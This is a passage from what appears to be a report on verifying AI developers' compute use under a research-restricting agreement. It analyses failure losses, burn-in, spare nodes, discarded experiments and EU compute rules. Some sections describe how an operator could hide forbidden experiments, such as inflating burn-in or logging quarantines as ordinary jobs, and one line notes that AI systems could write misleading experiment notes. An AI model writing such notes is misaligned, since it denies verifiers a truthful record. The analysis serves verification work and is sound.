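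Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of RSC-1's jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of its runtime. Checkpoints preserved most of that runtime. Kokolis and colleagues assume hourly checkpoints, so a failure wastes half an hour on average. At RSC-1's failure rate, a job on 4,096 GPUs would lose about 7% of its time to repeated work, and a job on 256 GPUs about 0.4%. Jobs on about 4,000 GPUs used only 12% of the GPU time, so the loss for the whole cluster should be well below 7%.

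A failure in one job can also waste compute in others, because the scheduler may stop smaller jobs to make room when a large one restarts. These stops caused 16% of the work lost to hardware failures on RSC-1. One job on 1,024 GPUs restarted 35 times and displaced other jobs 548 times. To explain the repeated work in the smaller jobs, the operator would need scheduler records showing which job displaced them.

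Meta could not reliably measure repeated work or restart time across these clusters. The 85–90% effective training time that Kokolis and colleagues report for the largest jobs is an estimate that assumes restarts and saves each take five minutes and jobs save at the ideal interval. An honest operator may therefore be unable to document its losses, even with years of experience and good scheduler records.

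### The runs side by side

| Run or cluster | Chips | Period | Interruptions | Per 1,000 chips per day | Productive share | What the share means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (Reflection) | 6,144 GB300 | 21.9 days | 103 recoveries | 0.77 | 77.0% | Time on steps kept in the model; other uses of the cluster count as lost |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | About 74 days (implied) | 678 | 0.29 | 95–97% | Effective training time after failures |
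| Meta at 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 100,000 | None | 80 a day | 0.80 | 44%, or 80% after redesign | Calculated from failure rate and recovery time |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 Hopper | 3 months | 175, with 20 manual restarts | 0.20 | Up to 97% | Productive time divided by the job's elapsed time |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 Hopper | 1 month | 125, with 31 manual restarts | 0.43 | Up to 97%, but lower than the dense run | As above |
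| Solar Open (Lablup) | 480 B200 | 1,294 hours | 23 abnormal endings | 0.89 | About 92–94% | Estimated here with the loss formula |
| Llama 3 405B (Borrill) | Up to 16,384 H100 | 54 days | 419 unexpected | 0.47 | Over 90% | Effective training time |
| RSC-1 (Kokolis and colleagues) | About 16,000 A100 | 11 months | 6.50 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.81 | 85–90% for the largest jobs | Estimated; time in the queue counts as lost |
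| RSC-2 (Kokolis and colleagues) | About 8,000 A100 | 11 months | 2.34 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.29 | 85–90% for the largest jobs | As above |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The productive shares in the table have different denominators. Kokolis and colleagues include a job's time in the queue but try to leave out failures that users cause. ByteDance divides by the job's elapsed time. Reflection includes days when its cluster did other work, and leaving them out would raise Beam's share from 77% to about 83%.

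The interruption counts also differ in what they include. Meta's list for the 32,000-GPU job includes 42 stops for host maintenance, while the Llama 3 figure leaves out planned stops. Some jobs end on schedule and lose almost no work. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open language model, on a Swiss public supercomputer. Its launch scripts saved a final checkpoint shortly before each allocation of chips expired, and training continued in the next allocation. A count of job endings in the scheduler would therefore be much higher than the number of failures.

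A run's peak chip count can overstate the compute it used. Apertus trained on up to 4,096 GPUs, and the run for its largest model took about three months and just over six million GPU-hours. Using all 4,096 for that long would have taken nearly nine million, so an interruption rate per GPU-hour based on the peak count would be about a third too low.

Goodput also misses slow steps, which can waste a lot of compute. Lablup cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs in production clusters and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. That is more than the total loss reported for the 32,000-GPU job. Most of the slowness came from uneven workloads and software pauses, not faulty chips, so repair records would not account for it. At level A, the lost time would appear as unexplained compute if the verifier assumed the job ran at normal speed.

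Some published figures cover periods that followed repairs. In the 32,000-GPU job, faulty GPU computation had been the most common cause of interruptions, but it fell to fourth after Meta fixed specific faults and aggressively removed GPUs that malfunctioned. After Meta began identifying servers that repeatedly caused failures on its research clusters, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. Better monitoring can also raise the measured failure rate. This often happened when Meta added new health checks, because they revealed faults that had probably been there all along.

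Companies also choose which runs to write about, and a company that wants to show off its infrastructure has a reason to pick a successful one. The "up to 97%" figure describes the best part of such a run. Researchers who propose a new recovery method have a reason to show how badly the old one performs, and Meta's 44% and the losses that Lao and colleagues project for 64,000 GPUs or more come from papers of this kind. Published figures for actual runs may therefore understate normal losses, while projections for larger clusters may overstate them.

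The projections are also not fully independent. Lao and colleagues expect losses of 16% at 64,000 GPUs and 32% at 128,000, based on a restart time of 4.45 minutes and the failure times that Kokolis and colleagues projected from RSC-1. With RSC-2's failure rate, the losses would be about a third as large.

Small clusters are a poor guide to how often failed jobs on large ones can resume on the same hardware without repairs. *Leto* cites one study in which this resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large ByteDance jobs, and another, with 256 GPUs, in which restarting the training software could resolve 73%. Failures resolved without repairs are harder for a verifier to confirm because they leave no replaced part or repair order.

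Most of the figures also describe a single run rather than the whole cluster. Llama 3 used 16,000 GPUs of a 24,000-GPU cluster, according to Lao and colleagues, so its effective training time leaves out a third of the chips. RSC-1 and RSC-2 had average utilization of 83% and 85%, so a verifier that counted every available chip-hour would have to account for the other 15–17% before looking at failures within jobs.

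### How much honest operators differ

With these reservations, interruption rates for the measured production runs and clusters range from 0.2 to 0.9 per 1,000 chips per day. ByteDance's 1,000-GPU job is well above that range because its engineers were still changing the training method. The reported share of time lost ranges from 3% to 23%, or from 3% to 15% if other uses of Beam's cluster are excluded.

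Differences in recovery contribute more to this spread than differences in failure rates. Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost five to eight minutes per interruption, Llama 3 less than 19, ByteDance's dense run about 22 and Beam about 46. Part of this difference comes from software. On 16,384 GPUs, ByteDance took 65 seconds to resume a job after a code change if it kept the machines and their software environment in place, and almost 13 minutes if it released all the machines and queued the job again. A verifier would therefore need restart times and checkpoint intervals as well as failure counts, because with failure counts alone it could misjudge an operator's losses several times over.

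For a 10,000-chip cluster that spends a month on one training run, the difference between a 3% loss and a 15% loss is 864,000 chip-hours. All of this would be unexplained at level A if the verifier counted available hours, but job records would explain most of it at level B.

The share of time lost to failures can vary almost as much within a single operator as across the whole group. If each failure loses half an hour, a job on 4,096 of RSC-1's GPUs would lose about 3% of its time in the months with the lowest failure rates and 19% in the months with the highest.

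## Burn-in, repair, spare capacity and maintenance

Training jobs never use every chip in a cluster. At any moment some nodes are under test, some are waiting for repair, and others are standing by to replace nodes that fail. Goodput figures usually leave these chips out because they aren't part of any training run. The scheduler's job records often leave them out too, because the scheduler can't assign work to nodes that staff are testing or repairing.

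### Burn-in of a new cluster

Factory tests miss many defective chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at ten or more times the industry's targets for every type of compute chip that data centers use. Operators therefore run new machines under heavy load before using them for real work.

Crusoe, a company that rents out GPUs, has published a procedure with up to 30 tests for each node (Akesson and Volta, 2026, *Healthy by design*). The first tests check that the node starts and that all its GPUs are visible. Later ones measure performance and apply sustained stress. According to Crusoe's documentation, one test makes each Nvidia GPU reach and hold its rated power under a continuous computing load. Another raises and lowers the load 20 times, because some faults in power delivery appear only when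 the load changes. Further tests make GPUs on several nodes exchange data. Before handing over a new cluster, Crusoe also runs training-style jobs across many nodes.

Akesson and Volta give no durations, and other published figures are rough. RDP, a hardware vendor, advises buyers to insist on no dropped network links in the last 48 hours of burn-in, so burn-in must last at least that long. For acceptance tests, RDP separately recommends finishing with a real training job of 12 to 48 hours on the full cluster. New types of hardware may need longer. In June 2026, CoreWeave (2026), another cloud company, announced that it had brought up a rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs. *Six hours off the truck*, a short article about that rack, says that the initial bring-up took six and a half hours but that the rack must also pass a 147-hour stress test before it carries production work.

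A burn-in of 48 to 72 hours takes up 2.2–3.3% of a cluster's first 90 days, and one of 147 hours takes up 6.8%. If the verifier balances the accounts every month, the shorter burn-in takes up 6.7–10% of the first month and nothing after that. On 10,000 GPUs, the shorter burn-in uses 480,000 to 720,000 GPU-hours. Burn-in's share of energy would be smaller than its share of time, because the GPUs do little while technicians test the processors, storage and network cards. If the cluster arrived in batches, the burn-in would be spread over several months.

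Some honest operators skip validation. *SuperBench* (2024) describes a validation system that Microsoft's Azure cloud uses in production. To estimate how much the system helped, the paper uses failure data from internal clusters with about 1,000 nodes, which had the same hardware as the cloud machines but never ran validation. A verifier therefore can't infer an operator's test load from its hardware.

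### From a failed node back to service

After bring-up, most testing happens in response to faults. In the cycle described in Reflection's report on Beam, software on every GPU node runs passive health checks, which don't disturb the node's work. If a node fails any of them, the scheduler stops placing new jobs on it, and a separate system attempts a repair, which may be a reboot, a power cycle or a handoff to the vendor. Before the node can return, it has to pass a 2 to 2.5 hour test that stresses its GPUs, CPU and network connections. Reflection also runs this test on nodes that join during a cluster's bring-up.

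Meta's research clusters follow a similar cycle, with checks every five minutes. Kokolis and colleagues explain that the clusters remove a node immediately if it has a serious fault, such as an inaccessible GPU, and restart its jobs elsewhere. If the fault is milder, they let the node finish its current job before removing it.

Retesting takes very little compute. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each one sends a server for repair, and each repaired server then spends 2.5 hours under test, the tests use 5.75 of the 24,000 server-hours that 1,000 servers supply in a day:

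$$\frac{2.3 \times 2.5}{1{,}000 \times 24} \approx 0.024\%$$

Even at the highest failure rate on Meta's RSC-1 cluster, about 17.5 per 1,000 servers per day, the share would be only 0.18%.

Nodes lose far more time waiting. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform on Azure that ran about 2,000 accelerators of a newly released type. In March 2025, the platform took an average of 27 hours to detect a faulty node and another 29 to validate its replacement. By July, after engineers had automated most of the process, the two steps together took about five hours. These times assume that replacement hardware was available immediately, so the real outages were longer. Over the same months, the share of accelerator-hours available for work rose from 86% to 98%, and unavailable capacity fell from about 192,000 accelerator-hours a month to about 34,000.

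A broken node is mostly idle, so an energy meter would register little of this loss. A verifier that counted every installed chip as available would find 14% of the compute missing in March and 2% in July. Problems other than hardware may also cause some of the delay. On the cluster that trained Solar Open, staff replaced some parts and didn't renew the GPU licenses afterwards, so the repaired nodes couldn't rejoin the pool. The training job failed to restart for hours because it couldn't get 60 nodes.

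Some faulty nodes pass burn-in because they are slow rather than broken. *Guard* (Liu, Patni et al., 2026) describes how Amazon deals with them. Its software compares the nodes in a training job and removes any that lag persistently. Each suspect node then goes through a "sweep" of one to two hours, which measures the sustained speed of its GPUs and tests its connections to other nodes. Amazon sweeps a node only after an anomaly or a repair, so the number of sweeps rises and falls with the number of suspected faults.

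Many of these tests find nothing wrong. In an evaluation of its detection, Guard flagged 124 of 1,000 healthy samples as slow. A verifier therefore shouldn't take many clean results in a test log as evidence that the operator invented the tests.

More testing should also reduce the compute lost to restarts and repeated steps. When Amazon adopted a more thorough sweep, the average time between failures rose from 9.2 to 16.7 hours. A verifier that allowed every operator the highest plausible figure for both testing and these losses would therefore be too generous.

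### Searches for silent data corruption

Some defective chips return wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), training pushes chips so hard that it can trigger defects factory stress tests would probably miss. The paper cites six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. In the paper's simulations, language models usually tolerated rare errors, but faults in some parts of a chip could ruin a run even at moderate rates.

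These faults take a long time to find because no error message identifies the chip. Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 interruptions from numerical errors in Meta's 32,000-GPU job to only seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

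Meta also developed a test for finding such servers. Training normally gives slightly different results each time, partly because some fast GPU algorithms are not exactly repeatable. The engineers turned those algorithms off, fixed the order of the data, and ran the same short training job on single servers. After a set number of steps, every healthy server should have produced an identical checkpoint, so any server with a different one was suspect.

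Testing seven eight-GPU servers for three days would use about 4,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.01% of what the 32,000-GPU job used over its roughly 74 days. A single two-hour check of all 4,000 servers would use 64,000 GPU-hours, or 0.1%. Those 64,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 90 of the 700-GPU-hour experiments behind many algorithmic innovations.

The test is a real training job, so its power draw looks like that of any other training run. But it is one of the easiest tests to verify, because the verifier can run the same job on a trusted machine with the same kind of chip and software and compare the checkpoints.

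### Spare and quarantined nodes

Spare nodes can take up a larger share of a cluster than all of this testing. Each of Beam's racks holds 18 four-GPU nodes. Reflection gives the 16 best-performing nodes in each rack to the main job and keeps the other two, 11% of the installed GPUs, as warm spares. The spares run lower-priority jobs, which the scheduler can pause when the main job needs a replacement.

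At 64 GPUs per rack, the 6,144 GPUs that pretrained Beam would have filled 96 racks. The racks would also have held 768 spare GPUs, which would have supplied about 404,000 GPU-hours over 21.9 days. That is more than the roughly 250,000 GPU-hours that went to other uses when the main job gave up its GPUs for 1.7 days. The run's goodput figures include none of the spares' GPU-hours. At level A, all of those hours would be unexplained if the verifier counted installed chips. At level B, the scheduler's job records would show the lower-priority jobs, though not necessarily what they computed.

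Even a few spare GPUs are enough for research. At 40% of the peak rate that Reflection uses for its MFU figures, the eight spares in one rack could complete a small experiment of 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about 39 hours.

Other operators keep fewer spares or use them differently. The Solar Open cluster had three spares among its 63 nodes, or 5%. On the platform *SIGMA* describes, about 5% of capacity stayed unused even after repairs became faster, mainly because users held accelerators back in case failures suddenly rose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* also describes warm backup machines, and Crusoe replaces failed nodes from a pool that has already passed burn-in. Idle spares add to the residual only if the verifier counts idle chips.

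Job records can also show a node as busy when nobody is using it. On the Solar Open cluster, operators isolated suspect nodes by starting single-node sessions on them, so the scheduler treated those nodes as occupied and left them out of the 60-node training job. Three nodes accounted for over half of all exclusions. Lablup found that such sessions covered all of the time that one node was excluded, and 793 hours (over 6,300 GPU-hours) of another's exclusion.

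The scheduler logged these quarantines as ordinary jobs, so a verifier that accepted every job record could count idle GPUs as explained compute. The verifier also can't assume that an excluded node was faulty. On Meta's research clusters, users excluded many nodes from at least one job, but Kokolis and colleagues found no strong link between these exclusions and failures.

### Maintenance and outages

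Routine repairs affect a few nodes at a time, but updates and power failures can affect them all. Firmware, the low-level software built into each device, sometimes needs an urgent update. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug switched storage drives into read-only mode and caused a growing number of failures. An operator may want to retest the machines after an update. Akesson and Volta note that a bad update can make a healthy node faulty, so Crusoe repeats the tests relevant to the change. A two-hour test of every node would use 0.3% of a month's capacity, more than ten times as much as routine retesting at Meta's failure rate.

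An outage can have the same effect. If Reflection had retested every node for 2.5 hours after one of Beam's fleet-wide power failures, the tests would have used about 15,400 GPU-hours. Retesting one four-GPU node for the same length of time after each of the run's 103 recoveries would have used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

| Activity | Basis for the estimate | Share of capacity | State of the chips | Timing |
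|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest after repair | 2.3 returns per 1,000 servers per day, 2.5 hours each | 0.02% | Busy | Steady |
| Check of all servers for silent data corruption | Two hours each, once in 74 days | 0.1% | Busy | All at once |
| Retest after an update to every node | Two hours per node | 0.3% of that month | Busy for part of the time | All at once |
| Burn-in of a new cluster | 48–72 hours | 6.7–10% of the first month, or 2.2–3.3% of the first 90 days | Busy for much of the time | Once per batch of nodes |
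| Nodes out of service | *SIGMA*, July and March 2025 | 2% and 14% | Mostly idle | Higher on new hardware |
| Spare nodes | Solar Open and Beam | 5% and 11% | Idle, or busy with other jobs | Constant |

A fixed monthly allowance for testing would therefore work badly. If it were large enough for a burn-in, it would leave several percent of the cluster's compute free for hidden work in every later month. If it covered only routine retests, an honest operator would exceed it whenever new machines arrived. The allowance has to be tied to events the verifier can confirm, such as a delivery or a power failure.

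### Why burn-in can hide other work

Burn-in runs chips near full power but leaves no model or dataset, and perhaps no log. An operator could therefore run forbidden experiments on new machines and claim that a three-day burn-in took five days. On 10,000 GPUs, the two extra days would provide 480,000 GPU-hours.

Power and network readings may not be enough to tell hardware tests from training. Good tests are designed to resemble real work, because operators most want to find faults that appear only during training. The pulsed power test has a regular rhythm, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that such rhythms can set off a detector that looks for training. Network tests use the same communication library as training jobs, and the final acceptance test may itself be a training job.

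Burn-in should produce similar power traces on all nodes of a given type, because the operator runs the same test suite on each. In AMD's acceptance guide, for example, operators establish a baseline for each server before they test the cluster and its network. Hidden research would probably lack this regularity, so a group of nodes with a different trace, or a much longer test than the others, would give the verifier a reason to ask questions. This check would be weaker for nodes suspected of being faulty, because technicians choose tests to fit the fault.

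### Records that would account for the time

The simplest remedy is to submit tests as scheduler jobs. Amazon already runs its sweeps this way, so each one can have a start time, an end time and a list of nodes. Some tests run within a user's own job. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) proposes running short checks on nodes already allocated to the job, just before the user's application starts. The job record then includes the time spent on the checks but doesn't separate it from the user's work. Tests that technicians run before a cluster has a scheduler would need a separate log.

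A history of each node's state would show when it left service and when it came back. Meta already counts how often each node in its research clusters becomes unavailable and how many repair tickets it has. With a full history, a verifier could check that every test followed a delivery, a fault or an update, and that the node was out of service during the test. The history has to follow the physical chips, because a repair on Azure can move a virtual machine to different hardware while the cluster continues to treat it as the same node. A history based on the node's name would then combine the records of two sets of GPUs and lose track of the set under repair.

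Repair tickets are stronger evidence when two organizations hold them. When the Azure platform finds a hardware fault, it automatically opens a ticket, attaches the diagnostic data, and sends the ticket to the separate team that services the machines. To fake a repair, the operator would have to create matching entries in both systems. But splitting the work between organizations can leave gaps in the records. If a cloud company runs the burn-in and a customer later declares what the cluster did, the customer may have no record of the tests, so the verifier would also need the cloud company's logs.

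Returned parts leave a physical trace, since a vendor that takes back a faulty GPU can confirm its serial number and the date of return. RDP advises buyers to archive each GPU's serial number, firmware version, error counts and test logs when they accept a cluster, which would give the verifier a starting point. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 nodes that repeatedly caused failures, and attributed 28% of the cases to GPUs and 21% to memory modules. Many repairs involve no new part, however, and a reboot leaves only log entries that the operator controls.

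For planned work, the operator could tell the verifier in advance which nodes it will take out of service, for how long, and which tests it will run before they return. The verifier could then pick some of those nodes and observe their tests. The operator can't give advance notice of a power failure, but the verifier could use the utility's records and the building's electricity meters to confirm when the power went out and how many machines lost it.

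## Failed, cancelled and exploratory work

Crashes, tests and repairs usually take up a modest share of a cluster's compute. Research takes up far more, because researchers run many training jobs before the one that produces the finished model. They try ideas on small models, compare settings, look for bugs and start long runs that they later abandon.

People often call this work "failed experiments", whether a job ended in an error, its user stopped it, or nobody used the result or even wrote it down. The scheduler records a final state for each job, usually completed, failed or cancelled. This shows whether the job ended in an error or its user stopped it, but not whether anyone used the result or wrote it down.

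A job's final state is weak evidence of whether its result was useful. Suppose researchers want to choose two hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how far each step moves the model's parameters). Testing every combination of four values for each takes 16 runs, together called a sweep. All 16 may be marked completed, although the researchers keep the settings from one and discard the other 15 models. Another job may be marked failed because it crashed just after saving a checkpoint, although the next job resumes from that checkpoint and finishes training the model.

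### Why cancelled jobs hold most of the GPU time

*SAKURAONE* describes a cluster of 800 H100s that one project used in early 2025 to adapt two language models of about 70 billion parameters to Japanese medicine. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of the allocated GPU time. Failed jobs were 16.9% of all jobs but accounted for only 0.3% of the time, so most must have stopped soon after they started.

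Much of the cancelled share probably isn't waste. Researchers often can't tell in advance how many steps a large model will need, so they set a generous maximum, watch the model's error during training, and stop the run when the model no longer improves or when the run clearly won't succeed. If they stop because the model has stopped improving, the last checkpoint is the model they wanted, but the scheduler still counts every hour of the run as cancelled. If users stop a run on 32 of these eight-GPU nodes after eight days, it adds about 49,000 GPU-hours to the cancelled total, even if they release the model the next day.

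The published figures don't separate these successful runs from the ones users gave up on. The 73.5% therefore can't be used to estimate what would be unexplained at level A, where the verifier sees only the finished runs that the operator declares.

The 0.3% for failed jobs isn't a measure of hardware faults either, because it includes errors in users' own code and excludes some hardware faults that led users to cancel their jobs. The cluster had 21 faults in three months. Staff recorded them in chat messages with imprecise times, so a verifier would struggle to tell which cancellations followed a fault.

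Older data from Shanghai AI Laboratory are similar. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes two clusters at the laboratory's Acme datacenter, with 4,704 A100s in total, from March to August 2023. About 40% of jobs failed, and jobs that completed used only 20–30% of GPU resources. The Shanghai researchers concluded that clusters urgently need better fault tolerance, whereas the SAKURAONE researchers thought their own high share of unfinished work reflected good management. Both could be right about their own clusters, but job states alone wouldn't show whether they are.

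Records from before large language models are a poor guide to what is normal now. Microsoft's Philly cluster (2017) and SenseTime's Helios clusters (2020) trained a mixture of smaller models. Their jobs requested an average of 1.9 and 3.7 GPUs respectively, compared with 6.3 at Acme, and the average Philly job ran 12.8 times as long as the average Acme job. A verifier that used Philly as its baseline could mistake a normal number of very short jobs for an attempt to split up a hidden project.

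### Profiling, debugging, interactive sessions and sweeps

Most jobs on a development cluster are small. On SAKURAONE, 76.9% of jobs ran on a single node, but they accounted for 1.8% of the GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3% of the total and accounted for 73.3% of the GPU time.

The large jobs also kept their chips much busier. Jobs on 17–32 nodes had a median GPU utilization of 98.4%, compared with 23.4% for jobs on one node and 17.7% for jobs on two. These small jobs spent roughly 70–75% of their time below 20% utilization. (The usual utilization counter can read 100% while a chip merely waits, so the high figure says less about real work than the low ones do.)

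Low utilization is normal for this kind of work. At Acme, one job tested a model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The job spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19.0% running the programs the model had written. The GPUs were generating answers for only about half of the job.

The table describes the main kinds of small-scale work. The lengths are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements.

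| Work | What it runs | Typical length | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling | A few steps of a real job, with software timing each part | Minutes | A job record and a file of timings |
| Debugging | A broken job, often in a smaller version, again and again | Seconds to hours per attempt | Many short jobs, error messages, changes to the code |
| Interactive session | Whatever the researcher types | Hours, with long idle gaps | One job record, perhaps a command history |
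| Hyperparameter sweep | The same training job with different settings | Hours to days per run | A group of similar jobs and a table of results |
| Evaluation | A saved model answering test questions | Minutes to hours | Scores |

Some diagnostic jobs are as large as real experiments. The SAKURAONE team measured how fast their cluster could train by running a public benchmark that trains a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, until it reaches a set quality. They also profiled the benchmark on 256 GPUs. The GPU they examined spent 81.7% of each step computing, 16.4% exchanging data and 1.9% idle.

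One run of this benchmark took 105 minutes on 256 GPUs, or about 450 GPU-hours. At the speed the team reports, that is about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, slightly more than the 10<sup>21</sup> that can be enough to develop an algorithmic innovation. The GPU-hours are lower than the 700 estimated earlier because the team's efficiency figure is a share of a peak rate about twice as high, which H100s reach with 8-bit numbers. A verifier could check a public benchmark by running it on similar chips and comparing the time, but would have no such reference for a researcher's private test.

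Debugging leaves messier records. On a cluster like the one that trained Solar Open, where most manually started sessions never reached training, a verifier would find dozens of short jobs that produced nothing. Error messages and code changes would explain each one, if anyone kept them.

For an interactive session, the scheduler records when the researcher received the GPUs and when they gave them back, but not the commands run in between. An experiment of 700 GPU-hours would take about 88 hours in a session on one eight-GPU node. Power readings could reveal such an experiment, because training would keep the chips busy for days, while chips in an ordinary interactive session often sit idle as the researcher reads or types.

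A sweep is easier to recognize because its jobs share the same code and differ only in a few settings. A verifier with the code and the results table could see why there were 16 runs instead of one. Without the code and table, it would see 16 separate training jobs and at most one finished model.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Final training runs may account for as little as a tenth of a developer's spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of these runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training of models it released.

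The total spending figures for the other two companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, come from documents they published before listing their shares in January 2026. The cost of each final run was estimated from the operations it required, a range of plausible MFU values and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Each year's spending was compared with the models released in a year that began one quarter later, to allow for the time between training and release.

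| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimates for the two Chinese companies are uncertain. The video model Hailuo 02 makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, which is probably too low because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only compute rented from other companies, so its true share may be below 12.3%.

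OpenAI's figure is also two years old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $50 billion covers more than research, and the split between experiments and final runs may have changed as spending grew.

Even so, these shares imply a much larger gap than any source of loss in the earlier sections. Spending on rented chips is roughly proportional to chip-hours. If a verifier at level A counted the chip-hours these companies used for R&D and accepted only final training runs as an explanation, 77–90% of those chip-hours would be unexplained. By comparison, most large runs lose between 3% and 15% of their time to failures and restarts.

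The gap would be somewhat smaller if the verifier estimated operations instead of chip-hours, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. If final runs took 10% of the chip-hours and had twice the average MFU of everything else, they would account for about 18% of the operations, leaving 82% unexplained.

Denain and Wu note that, besides exploratory work, this remainder includes generating synthetic data (training material that models produce) and training models that the company never releases. An operator could declare the synthetic data and the unreleased models, which would shrink the gap at level A, but it could hardly declare experiments the same way, because many have no finished product to name.

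### An owner, a time and a size, but no purpose

At level B, where the verifier sees every job record in the scheduler, nearly all of this compute has some explanation. Acme's job log, for example, records each job's submission, start and end times, its final state, the GPUs and memory it requested, and the directory it ran in, whose name may hint at the job's purpose. Yet even the Shanghai researchers, who worked with these clusters, labeled some jobs "other" when they sorted them into types such as pretraining and evaluation.

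A job's type doesn't reveal its purpose. A three-day training run on eight GPUs could test a new set of medical records, a repaired server or a method for making future models more capable. All three jobs could have the same owner. A treaty that restricts research toward superintelligence might forbid only the last one, so the verifier would need to know the job's purpose, which the scheduler doesn't record.

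Operators could require researchers to write one entry stating each project's purpose, and then label the project's jobs automatically. Recording the purpose at the time would be more reliable than asking months later, when people may have forgotten an abandoned idea or left the company. One entry per project would also be more practical than one per job. Acme ran 684,000 GPU jobs in six months, or about 3,700 a day, and the median job lasted two minutes. Nobody would write a useful explanation for each of those.

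Operators could also exempt small jobs. On SAKURAONE, jobs on more than four nodes were 13.6% of all jobs but held 95.4% of the GPU time, so explaining those alone would cover most of the compute. However, if the cluster had been fully occupied for three months, the exempt jobs would have held about 79,000 GPU-hours, enough for more than 110 experiments of 700 GPU-hours each. The exemption would save a lot of paperwork, but it could leave out most of the experiments that matter to a research agreement.

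A useful entry would give the question behind the project, the version of the code, the data, the size of the largest model and what happened to the results. The verifier could check some of this against other evidence. For instance, if an entry describes a hardware test but the code contains a new training method, the operator would need to explain the mismatch. If AI systems design and launch the experiments, their instructions and working notes could supply much of the record with little extra work, although a dishonest operator could have them write misleading notes.

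Abandoned work would be the hardest to document. A researcher who gets a disappointing result may move on, leaving a job record and a folder of files that somebody later deletes. If the project already has an entry in the operator's records, the operator only has to add that it ended and whether anyone kept its output. Keeping the code and settings for a fixed period would let the verifier repeat part of the work even if the researcher wrote nothing about the result.

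### How rules on training compute treat discarded runs

Existing rules on training compute don't require records of this kind. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under the European Commission's *Annex* (2025) to its guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They may leave out compute that helps only through what people learn from it, which covers exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. They may also leave out evaluations and other purely diagnostic work.

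If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data, keeps the best ten for training and doesn't make the data public, it has to count the compute for all 100. If the whole experiment fails and the developer discards all the data, it doesn't have to count any of that compute. So two identical jobs may be counted differently depending on what the developer later decides to do with the output, and a scheduler has no record of that decision.

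The guidelines also accept estimates accurate to within 30%. For a model at the threshold, 30% is 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which equals 3,000 small experiments of 10<sup>21</sup> operations each.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, also recommends leaving out discarded branches and failed experiments. It would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. To limit paperwork, it would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of the training compute, unless the regulator asks for it.

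These exclusions are reasonable for a threshold used to estimate a particular model's capability, since an abandoned run adds nothing directly to that model. But for an agreement restricting research, the lessons that people or AI systems take from such runs would matter. An operator could follow the EU guidance exactly and still have no compute total for the work such an agreement would restrict.

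Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count almost all the money and compute a project uses, including for model versions that the developer trained and then dropped. They worry that a narrow rule would encourage developers to move compute into exempt activities. As an example, they cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the cost of training another model that helped teach it. They also criticize the *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, for excluding discarded branches.

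Casper and colleagues acknowledge that basic research is a grey area, because a company's projects are never completely separate and a technique from one may end up in another. They propose that developers justify every estimate and exemption in itemized, auditable reports. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, if the developer can show that it doesn't make models more capable. To show that, the developer would need a record of what the work was for, much like the one a research agreement would require.

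### Would purpose records expose research secrets?

Developers have good reason to keep such records private. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor can reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost once it learns which ideas work. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final runs. A list of the ideas it tried would be valuable to a rival, even if it covered only the failures, because the rival could avoid repeating them.

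Companies already guard this kind of information closely. Erben and colleagues found that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or of how it divided its compute. They also expect cloud companies to resist checks that could compromise their clients' confidentiality. Under an agreement that restricts research, a leak could help competitors and also spread the methods that the agreement was meant to contain.

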